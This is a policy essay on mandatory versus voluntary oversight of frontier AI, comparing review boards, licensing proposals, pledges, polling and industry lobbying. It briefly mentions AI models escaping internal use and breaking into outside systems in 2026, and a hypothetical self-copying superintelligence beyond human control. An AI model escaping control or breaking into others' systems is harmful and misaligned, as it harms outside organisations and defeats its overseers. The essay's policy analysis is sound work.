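OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The committee consists of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who does not sit on the company's own board.

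OpenAI's committee can veto a release, a power Google's council never had, and the agreement with two states should make the committee harder to abolish. But its members are OpenAI's own directors, and the public does not see their deliberations. A veto on release may also come too late if staff have already been using the model for months. The White House accord gives its board committees no such veto.

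### Expertise, secrecy and timing

A compulsory board for frontier AI would need members who understand the models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), which draws on workshops with 42 people from universities and companies, found that many ethics committees lack the training and resources to review AI research. Their members are often unpaid volunteers. Committees have approved some questionable work, including image recognition software meant to identify gay people.

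Experts on frontier models are even scarcer, and many work for the companies that a board would review. A board might miss a serious danger without their help, but appointing them would create conflicts of interest, such as METR had when it examined Anthropic. Higher pay and a ban on holding shares in AI companies would help, though neither would quickly produce more experts.

Companies' secrecy is less of an obstacle to review itself, because a board can read confidential documents, as IRBs do with drug companies' plans. But secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to judge the board. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that many corporate ethics committees do not publish their procedures or decisions, and use strict non-disclosure agreements with outside experts. If a mandatory board worked under the same restrictions, the public would have to trust that it was competent.

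The timing of review is a harder problem. Ethics committees traditionally assess a project once, before it starts, but developers cannot know exactly what a frontier model can do until they have trained it. A board would probably have to decide at least three times: before a large training run, before staff used the model widely, and before its release. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends review in stages for risky AI research, and some of the health organisations in Hadley's study already do this.

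Three stages of review would add two and a half to four and a half months if each took as long as an average full review by a government or university IRB. Companies could avoid some of that delay by continuing to work while they waited, but only if the board could still make them stop.

### A committee designed for AI research

Sara Jordan, a specialist in public administration, tried to design a more suitable board in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), which borrows features from three existing systems. She takes two features from IRBs: a short statement of ethical principles, like the Belmont Report, and a public register of projects, like those for clinical trials. She also wants AI specialists to have real influence, as veterinarians do on animal research committees. Her committee would have at least seven human members, including one from outside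 the institution, and eventually a member to represent the interests of AI systems.

The biosafety committees that grew out of the gene-splicing rules are her main model. They sort organisms into four risk groups, and Jordan proposes four for AI:

| Risk group | What the system could do | Jordan's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to people's or animals' welfare or decision-making | Software that adjusts a game to the player |
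| 2 | Limited harm, if nobody takes precautions in time | A diagnostic tool that erodes doctors' own skills |
| 3 | Significant harm, so developers should create countermeasures alongside the system | AI that forms emotional bonds with people |
| 4 | Irreparable harm, with countermeasures still a distant prospect | A superintelligence that copies itself beyond human control |

A local committee would handle the less risky projects, while a federal committee would also review those in the top two risk groups. Classroom demonstrations on isolated systems would be exempt. Senator Warner's proposed AI Safety Board would also be national, but Jordan's federal committee would sit above a network of local ones.

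One objection is that companies would have to reveal trade secrets, especially in a public register. Jordan replies that drug companies list their trials publicly and still protect their commercial interests. This answer is reasonable for basic facts, such as who is running a project and for how long, but less convincing for test results, as Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence suggests.

The risk groups may be a greater weakness. Biologists usually know which organism they are working with, but a single general-purpose model can correct spelling, advise doctors and help design its own successor, so it would belong in several groups at once. Its abilities might also move it into a higher group partway through training. The committee could place every frontier model in the top group until tests showed it belonged in a lower one, much as NIH began with strict rules for gene splicing and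 later relaxed them. The federal committee would then have to review every frontier model, leaving little work for the local bodies.

Jordan acknowledges that Congress would have to authorise the federal committee. Congress would also have to extend the system to companies, since the gene-splicing rules bound only institutions that took NIH money. She also warns that review systems can become slow and rigid, and that powerful interests can capture them.

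### Licensed private overseers

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, thinks a government regulator would be too slow and too open to political pressure. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies to set safety standards. An AI company could choose one of these bodies to audit it every year. The body would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, because individual models change too often to be a good basis for rules.

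Joining would be voluntary, but a certified company would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused its models. If a criminal used the company's chatbot to plan a fraud, the victims could not sue the company. Ball compares this to a telephone company whose customers commit fraud by phone.

A company would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A certified company would still be liable for its own use of AI. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from internal use and harms outsiders. Certification would therefore not have shielded companies from lawsuits over the break-ins of 2026.

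The main objection is that companies would choose the most lenient overseer. Drug companies can already choose among commercial review boards, and one board approved a fictitious surgical gel that two others had rejected. Ball's answer is that the commission could revoke a negligent private overseer's licence, and every company it had certified would then lose its legal protection. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid an overseer with careless clients.

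This reply is ingenious, but it works only if the commission is willing to act. Revoking a licence could expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits on the same day, including some that had done nothing wrong. Ball himself calls the penalty "a blunt instrument" and wants it only for serious misconduct. Officials might hesitate to use it until after a disaster, and companies could reasonably expect this. Smaller penalties, such as fines on the private body or a ban on taking new clients, would be easier to impose early.

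## Which conditions made oversight binding, and which of them hold for frontier AI

Jordan's federal committee, Ball's licensed overseers and Senator Warner's safety board would all need an act of Congress. Congress passed such an act for experiments on people in 1974, but let the gene-splicing bills die a few years later. Seven conditions might explain why some oversight became binding and some did not:

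1. The public learned of a harm with identifiable victims.
2. A gatekeeper, such as a funder or regulator, could withhold money or access to a market.
3. A review practice already existed, so a law only had to make it compulsory.
4. People in the field broadly agreed on standards of conduct.
5. Opponents were weak or divided.
6. The activity could not easily move abroad or lose out to foreign rivals.
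7. Those who could impose a rule did not accept a voluntary programme as a substitute.

### The cases compared

Of the seven cases in the table, only the first four ended in a binding rule. The gene-splicing column covers only the bills that would have applied to everyone, because NIH's rules already bound grant holders. All the grades are judgments, and a reader could reasonably reverse several of them.

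| Condition | Human experiments (1974) | South Africa code (1986) | Bangladesh Accord (2013) | French and German due diligence laws | Gene-splicing bills (1977–80) | UN code (1992) | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Existing review practice | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
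| Agreed standards | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Weak or divided opposition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Unclear |
| Little scope to move or lose to rivals | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| No accepted substitute | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Result | Prior approval of funded research | Compulsory code, weak penalties | Enforceable contract | Duty to plan and report | No general law | No code | Voluntary programme |

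Identifiable victims and agreed standards preceded both binding and voluntary oversight. Responsible Care followed a disaster and had detailed codes, but it stayed voluntary. NIH imposed gene-splicing rules on its grant holders before anyone had been harmed. Scandal seems to matter more for passing a statute than for getting a funder to set conditions. An existing review practice doesn't guarantee a law either, since universities already had biosafety committees when Congress dropped the gene-splicing bills.

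Foreign competition does not reliably predict whether a rule passes. Brands signed the Accord even though they could have moved their orders to another country, and France passed its due diligence law even though French companies have foreign rivals that no such law covers. Competition may better predict how much a rule demands, since the EU cited competitiveness as its reason for cutting back its directive.

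Oversight was strongest where a strong gatekeeper backed it. Only the ethics boards and NIH's gene-splicing system could stop work before it began, and both depended on a gatekeeper's power to withhold a grant or, for drugs, permission to sell. The French and German laws have weaker gatekeepers and require no prior permission.

Weak or divided opposition and the lack of an accepted substitute are the two conditions that best match the results, but their grades are also the most easily biased by hindsight. Anyone who grades the opposition after a vote will be inclined to call the losing side weak, and a voluntary programme looks inadequate once a law has replaced it. Germany is the most reliable case because the government set its test of voluntary action in advance.

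### When a pledge pays

Companies can influence the last condition themselves by offering a substitute for regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats a campaign for regulation rather like a new competitor entering a market. Campaigning takes time and money, so people do it only if they expect to gain enough from a law. If companies restrain themselves first, a law has less to add and fewer people think campaigning is worth the effort. Companies deter their critics this way by making them better off, whereas a business normally deters a competitor by making the market less attractive to enter.

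Forestalling a law with a pledge saves an industry money when the pledge costs less than the amount by which it lowers the law's expected cost. Suppose a law would cost an industry 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 50. A pledge that costs 20 and cuts the chance to 20% would lower the law's expected cost to 20. The industry's total expected cost would then be 40, so the pledge would save it 10.

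Suppose a serious incident raises the chance of a law to 90% without a pledge and 80% with one. The expected cost is then 90 without the pledge and 100 with it (20 for the pledge plus 80 for the law). A pledge saves money if it costs less than the law's cost multiplied by the reduction in the law's chance of passing. That product falls from 30 before the incident to 10 after it, so the industry would do better to spend its effort on shaping the law. A milder law that cost 60, for instance, would save the industry 30 compared with the expected cost of 90, even if that law were certain to pass.

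The example treats an industry as a single decision-maker, but each company benefits from its rivals' pledges and may hope to avoid the expense of its own. It also assumes that the pledge is wasted if a law passes, although a company that has already hired safety staff will find it cheaper to comply.

Maxwell and colleagues studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew. The members may also have put pressure on companies in other ways, such as complaining to local managers. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon mentions that companies may reduce pollution voluntarily to save money too, since pollution can be a symptom of inefficient production.

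Industry efforts to forestall regulation can harm the public even if regulation eventually comes. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later theoretical paper, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but delays regulation. Frontier AI developers could release several generations of models during a delay of a year or two.

The AI companies' actions in autumn 2026 fit both halves of the example. Six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Anthropic, was also circulating its own draft law. However, they may have had other motives, including concern about the risks.

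### Does voluntary action lower support for a law?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the idea on the people who would have to demand or pass a law. They surveyed 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group; 1,722 people who had signed a climate change petition; 1,708 members of the American public; and two groups of government officials, 923 in 2015 and 608 in 2016.

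The questions covered six environmental issues, including tuna fishing, wind turbines and genetically modified food. On plastic packaging, for example, people first said whether the government should ban plastic containers for food and drink. They then imagined that either all manufacturers or only half of them had voluntarily promised to use at least 70% recycled plastic, a demanding target, or 30%, a modest one. Finally, they answered the question about the ban again.

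Malhotra and colleagues report the results for the two activist groups in the paper's supporting information, on a scale where 100 means full support for regulation. Among the Audubon group, a demanding promise by every company lowered support by 20 or 21 points, depending on whether they considered the issue first, second or third. A modest promise by every company lowered it by 13 to 16 points, and a promise by only half the companies lowered it by at most three. The effects on the petition signers were slightly smaller but followed the same pattern. Modest promises also made the public and the officials less supportive of strict rules.

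Malhotra (2019) describes simulations in which supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases without any voluntary action, 16% when the whole industry made modest promises, and 4% when it made demanding ones. So the number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective", and that outside bodies may therefore need to audit companies and publish their findings.

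The promises in the experiment were imaginary, and people had no reason to suspect the companies would break them. Real AI companies have a record that voters can look up, including Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause. Outside an experiment, a pledge might even increase support for a law by drawing attention to a problem. The officials' answers are also less representative than the other respondents', because fewer than one in ten of the officials invited completed the survey, and at least three-quarters of those who did worked in local government.

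The rules in the survey were mostly outright bans or strict standards. The closest equivalent for AI would be compulsory approval, so a pledge might weaken support for that but have little effect on support for disclosure. The White House accord also lacks the broad participation that mattered most in the experiments, since Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it.

### What medicine had and AI development lacked

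Companies might keep voluntary promises better if their staff belonged to a profession with strong ethics, as doctors do. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubted that AI developers had such a profession. By then, at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled the classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that such principles work in medicine because of the institutions around them, and listed four differences between the two fields.

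Doctors share the aim of patient health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers owe their main duties to shareholders. Mittelstadt acknowledged that their employees can protest, but thought they often suffered serious personal consequences for it. SB 53 has reduced that risk in California by prohibiting retaliation against those who report dangers. Otherwise the difference remains. A stray AI model can break into the systems of a company that was never the developer's client, and the developer does not owe that company the duties a doctor owes a patient.

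Medicine also has a long professional history of revising its standards after failures. Mittelstadt wrote that AI development had not gone through comparable "transformative moments". The break-ins of 2026 could become one, and the employees who spoke out that September evidently felt a duty to someone besides their employer. But unlike doctors, who can lose the right to practise, AI developers still need no licence.

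The biggest change since 2019 is in methods for putting principles into practice. Companies now have safety frameworks, and Europe's code of practice sets out in some detail what its signatories should assess and when. These methods are hardly proven, though. METR and Anthropic, for instance, could not agree on whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds. Mittelstadt may also have overestimated medicine's methods, since researchers have found very little evidence on whether ethics boards protect participants.

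Finally, patients could sue negligent doctors, and medical boards could punish them. AI developers faced few comparable penalties outside areas such as privacy. European and Californian law now allows fines against the companies, which fits Mittelstadt's advice to focus more on organisations than on individual staff. He cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that having an ethics code made no detectable difference to behaviour. Codes worked only where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. SB 53 adds outside enforcement, but only of the commitments each company chooses to write.

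Mittelstadt's argument was mainly about broad values such as fairness, which people with different politics disagree about. Much of frontier AI safety concerns narrower dangers, and hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help make a biological weapon. Agreement on standards may therefore be easier than it was for the 84 sets of principles, though companies still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

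Mittelstadt proposed, among other remedies, licensing developers of high-risk AI, starting with systems such as police facial recognition. Neither the EU nor the two American states have done this for frontier AI. A licence would create a gatekeeper, which American AI policy lacks. However, Mittelstadt noted that earlier proposals to license computing professionals had made little progress.

### How frontier AI measures up

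The condition of having victims holds only partly for frontier AI. The break-ins harmed organisations such as Hugging Face, but legislators cannot point to injured people like the men in Tuskegee. Public concern has grown anyway. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 21% of Americans named AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress in October, up from 7% in December 2025, the largest increase of any issue in the survey. Supporters of regulation face the risk that concern will fade if nothing worse happens, as concern about gene splicing did.

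**Europe has a gatekeeper for frontier AI, but the United States does not.** The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, though only after its release. American agencies have no such power over frontier models in general. The US government has some leverage as a customer, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. But a company can survive without the government's business, while a university hospital in 1966 could hardly have continued its research without federal money.

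**Frontier AI partly meets the condition of an existing review practice.** Most leading developers have safety frameworks, and California and New York have passed laws requiring them. Outside review is much less common. METR's work at Anthropic is the most thorough example, and the White House accord should soon add audits at six companies. If the audits go well, a legislature could make them compulsory at little extra cost to those companies, as the 1974 Act did with review boards. No outsider yet has the power to approve a model, so Congress would have to design the approval process itself.

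Frontier AI companies have partly agreed on standards. Their frameworks cover many of the same dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but companies set their own thresholds and disagree about some risks, such as persuasion. American review boards also began without detailed common standards, so incomplete agreement probably doesn't rule out binding oversight.

**Weak or divided opposition.** The industry is divided but not weak, and its factions are spending a great deal of money against each other. Much of it goes through super PACs, political groups that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival networks. OpenAI's president and investors in the company fund Leading the Future, which began in August 2025. Public First, which says it supports tighter rules, started a few months later,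 and its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z aim to block state AI rules and punish legislators who promote them. A contest like the one over Bores can be a warning to other legislators, whoever wins.

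Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations by AI companies and leading individuals before the midterms at more than $180 million. This figure includes money from Anthropic, so it does not measure opposition to regulation. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, also attribute the spending to divisions within the industry. Researchers in the 1970s were more united against the gene-splicing bills than the AI industry is against regulation.

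The donors may also have gotten less for their money than they hoped. Sledge found that the AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, apparently because the public had turned against AI. But President Trump has opposed new rules, and his power to veto a bill does not depend on the super PACs.

Oversight was binding partly because the organizations it covered had little scope to move elsewhere or lose out to rivals. That condition does not hold for frontier AI. Competition with China is the White House's main argument against regulation, and an American law could slow American companies without making Chinese models safer. A law could still apply to every model sold in the United States, including foreign ones, as European law does in its own market, and American companies would find it hard to give up their home customers. Such a law would be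 weakest for models whose weights anyone can download, because a seller can obey it while copies of its model circulate beyond any regulator's reach.

**No accepted substitute.** Whether this condition holds depends on who is deciding. President Trump has accepted a voluntary accord, while California, New York and the EU have passed laws. The public seems closer to those who passed laws. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people in October, in which 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day. When Navigator Research asked whether people wanted more regulation, 66% said yes, up six points from December 2025.

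Both surveys took place after the accord, so it does not seem to have satisfied most people, though many may never have heard of it. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll with a similar result. The public has little trust in companies to supervise themselves. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts, 33% a new agency like the Food and Drug Administration, and 21% AI companies.

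General support for regulation does not amount to a demand for approval power. According to MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority would also require companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. Either proposal could mean a strict licence or a light inspection. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

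Voters also have other worries. In Navigator Research's survey, 61% named inflation and the cost of living as a top priority, three times as many as named AI. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. A politician who blocks an AI bill may therefore lose few votes, even if most voters wanted it to pass.

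### The case for each forecast

Legislators have come closer to compulsory approval than the list of failed bills suggests. Those in California and New York voted for limits on releases, and the Senate talks of September 2026 covered a power to block unsafe models.

The main condition missing for frontier AI is a disaster with human victims. The thalidomide and Rana Plaza disasters helped get existing proposals adopted, and a fatal AI accident could do the same for the AI bills that have failed so far. By then, auditors might also have some experience inside the companies that an approval system could build on.

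This forecast's weakness is that nobody can predict when the event it depends on will happen. Even after Tuskegee, review boards gained approval power only over research that the government already paid for, whereas an AI law would have to cover private companies.

Oversight of frontier AI could stay voluntary. A bill still has to get past the Senate and the president, and the accord gives cautious legislators a reason to wait. Amazon and Microsoft could still join the accord, which would make it look more like the industry-wide promises that reduced support for regulation in Malhotra's experiments. If the auditors find nothing alarming and no model hurts anybody, the pressure for regulation may ease. Congress might then override the state laws and put little in their place. There is precedent for this in the UN and OECD standards for multinational companies, which have stayed voluntary for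 decades.

But oversight is already partly mandatory. Congress could override the laws of California and New York, but it cannot repeal the EU's, and the largest American developers sell their models in Europe. The forecast is more plausible if it concerns only the decision to release a model, which all these laws initially leave to the company.

Compulsory disclosure, with standards that companies write themselves, is already the law in California. New York will follow in January, and the EU has a stricter version. This approach needs few of the seven conditions. A state can require a company to publish its safety framework without first agreeing on the right thresholds or hiring enough experts to test every model. It also doesn't have to delay a release, so the argument about China is weaker. Two governors rejected limits on release but signed laws of this kind, and France and Germany used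 a similar method for supply chains.

Companies may also come to prefer such a law. Once they have to publish frameworks in California, a single national version would add little to their compliance costs and would protect them from stricter state rules. They would be accepting the milder law, as in the invented example.

The arrangement would be most vulnerable after an accident at a company that had followed its own framework. In California, the Attorney General might then have no breach to punish, and legislators would have to explain why the company had been free to decide how much risk was acceptable.
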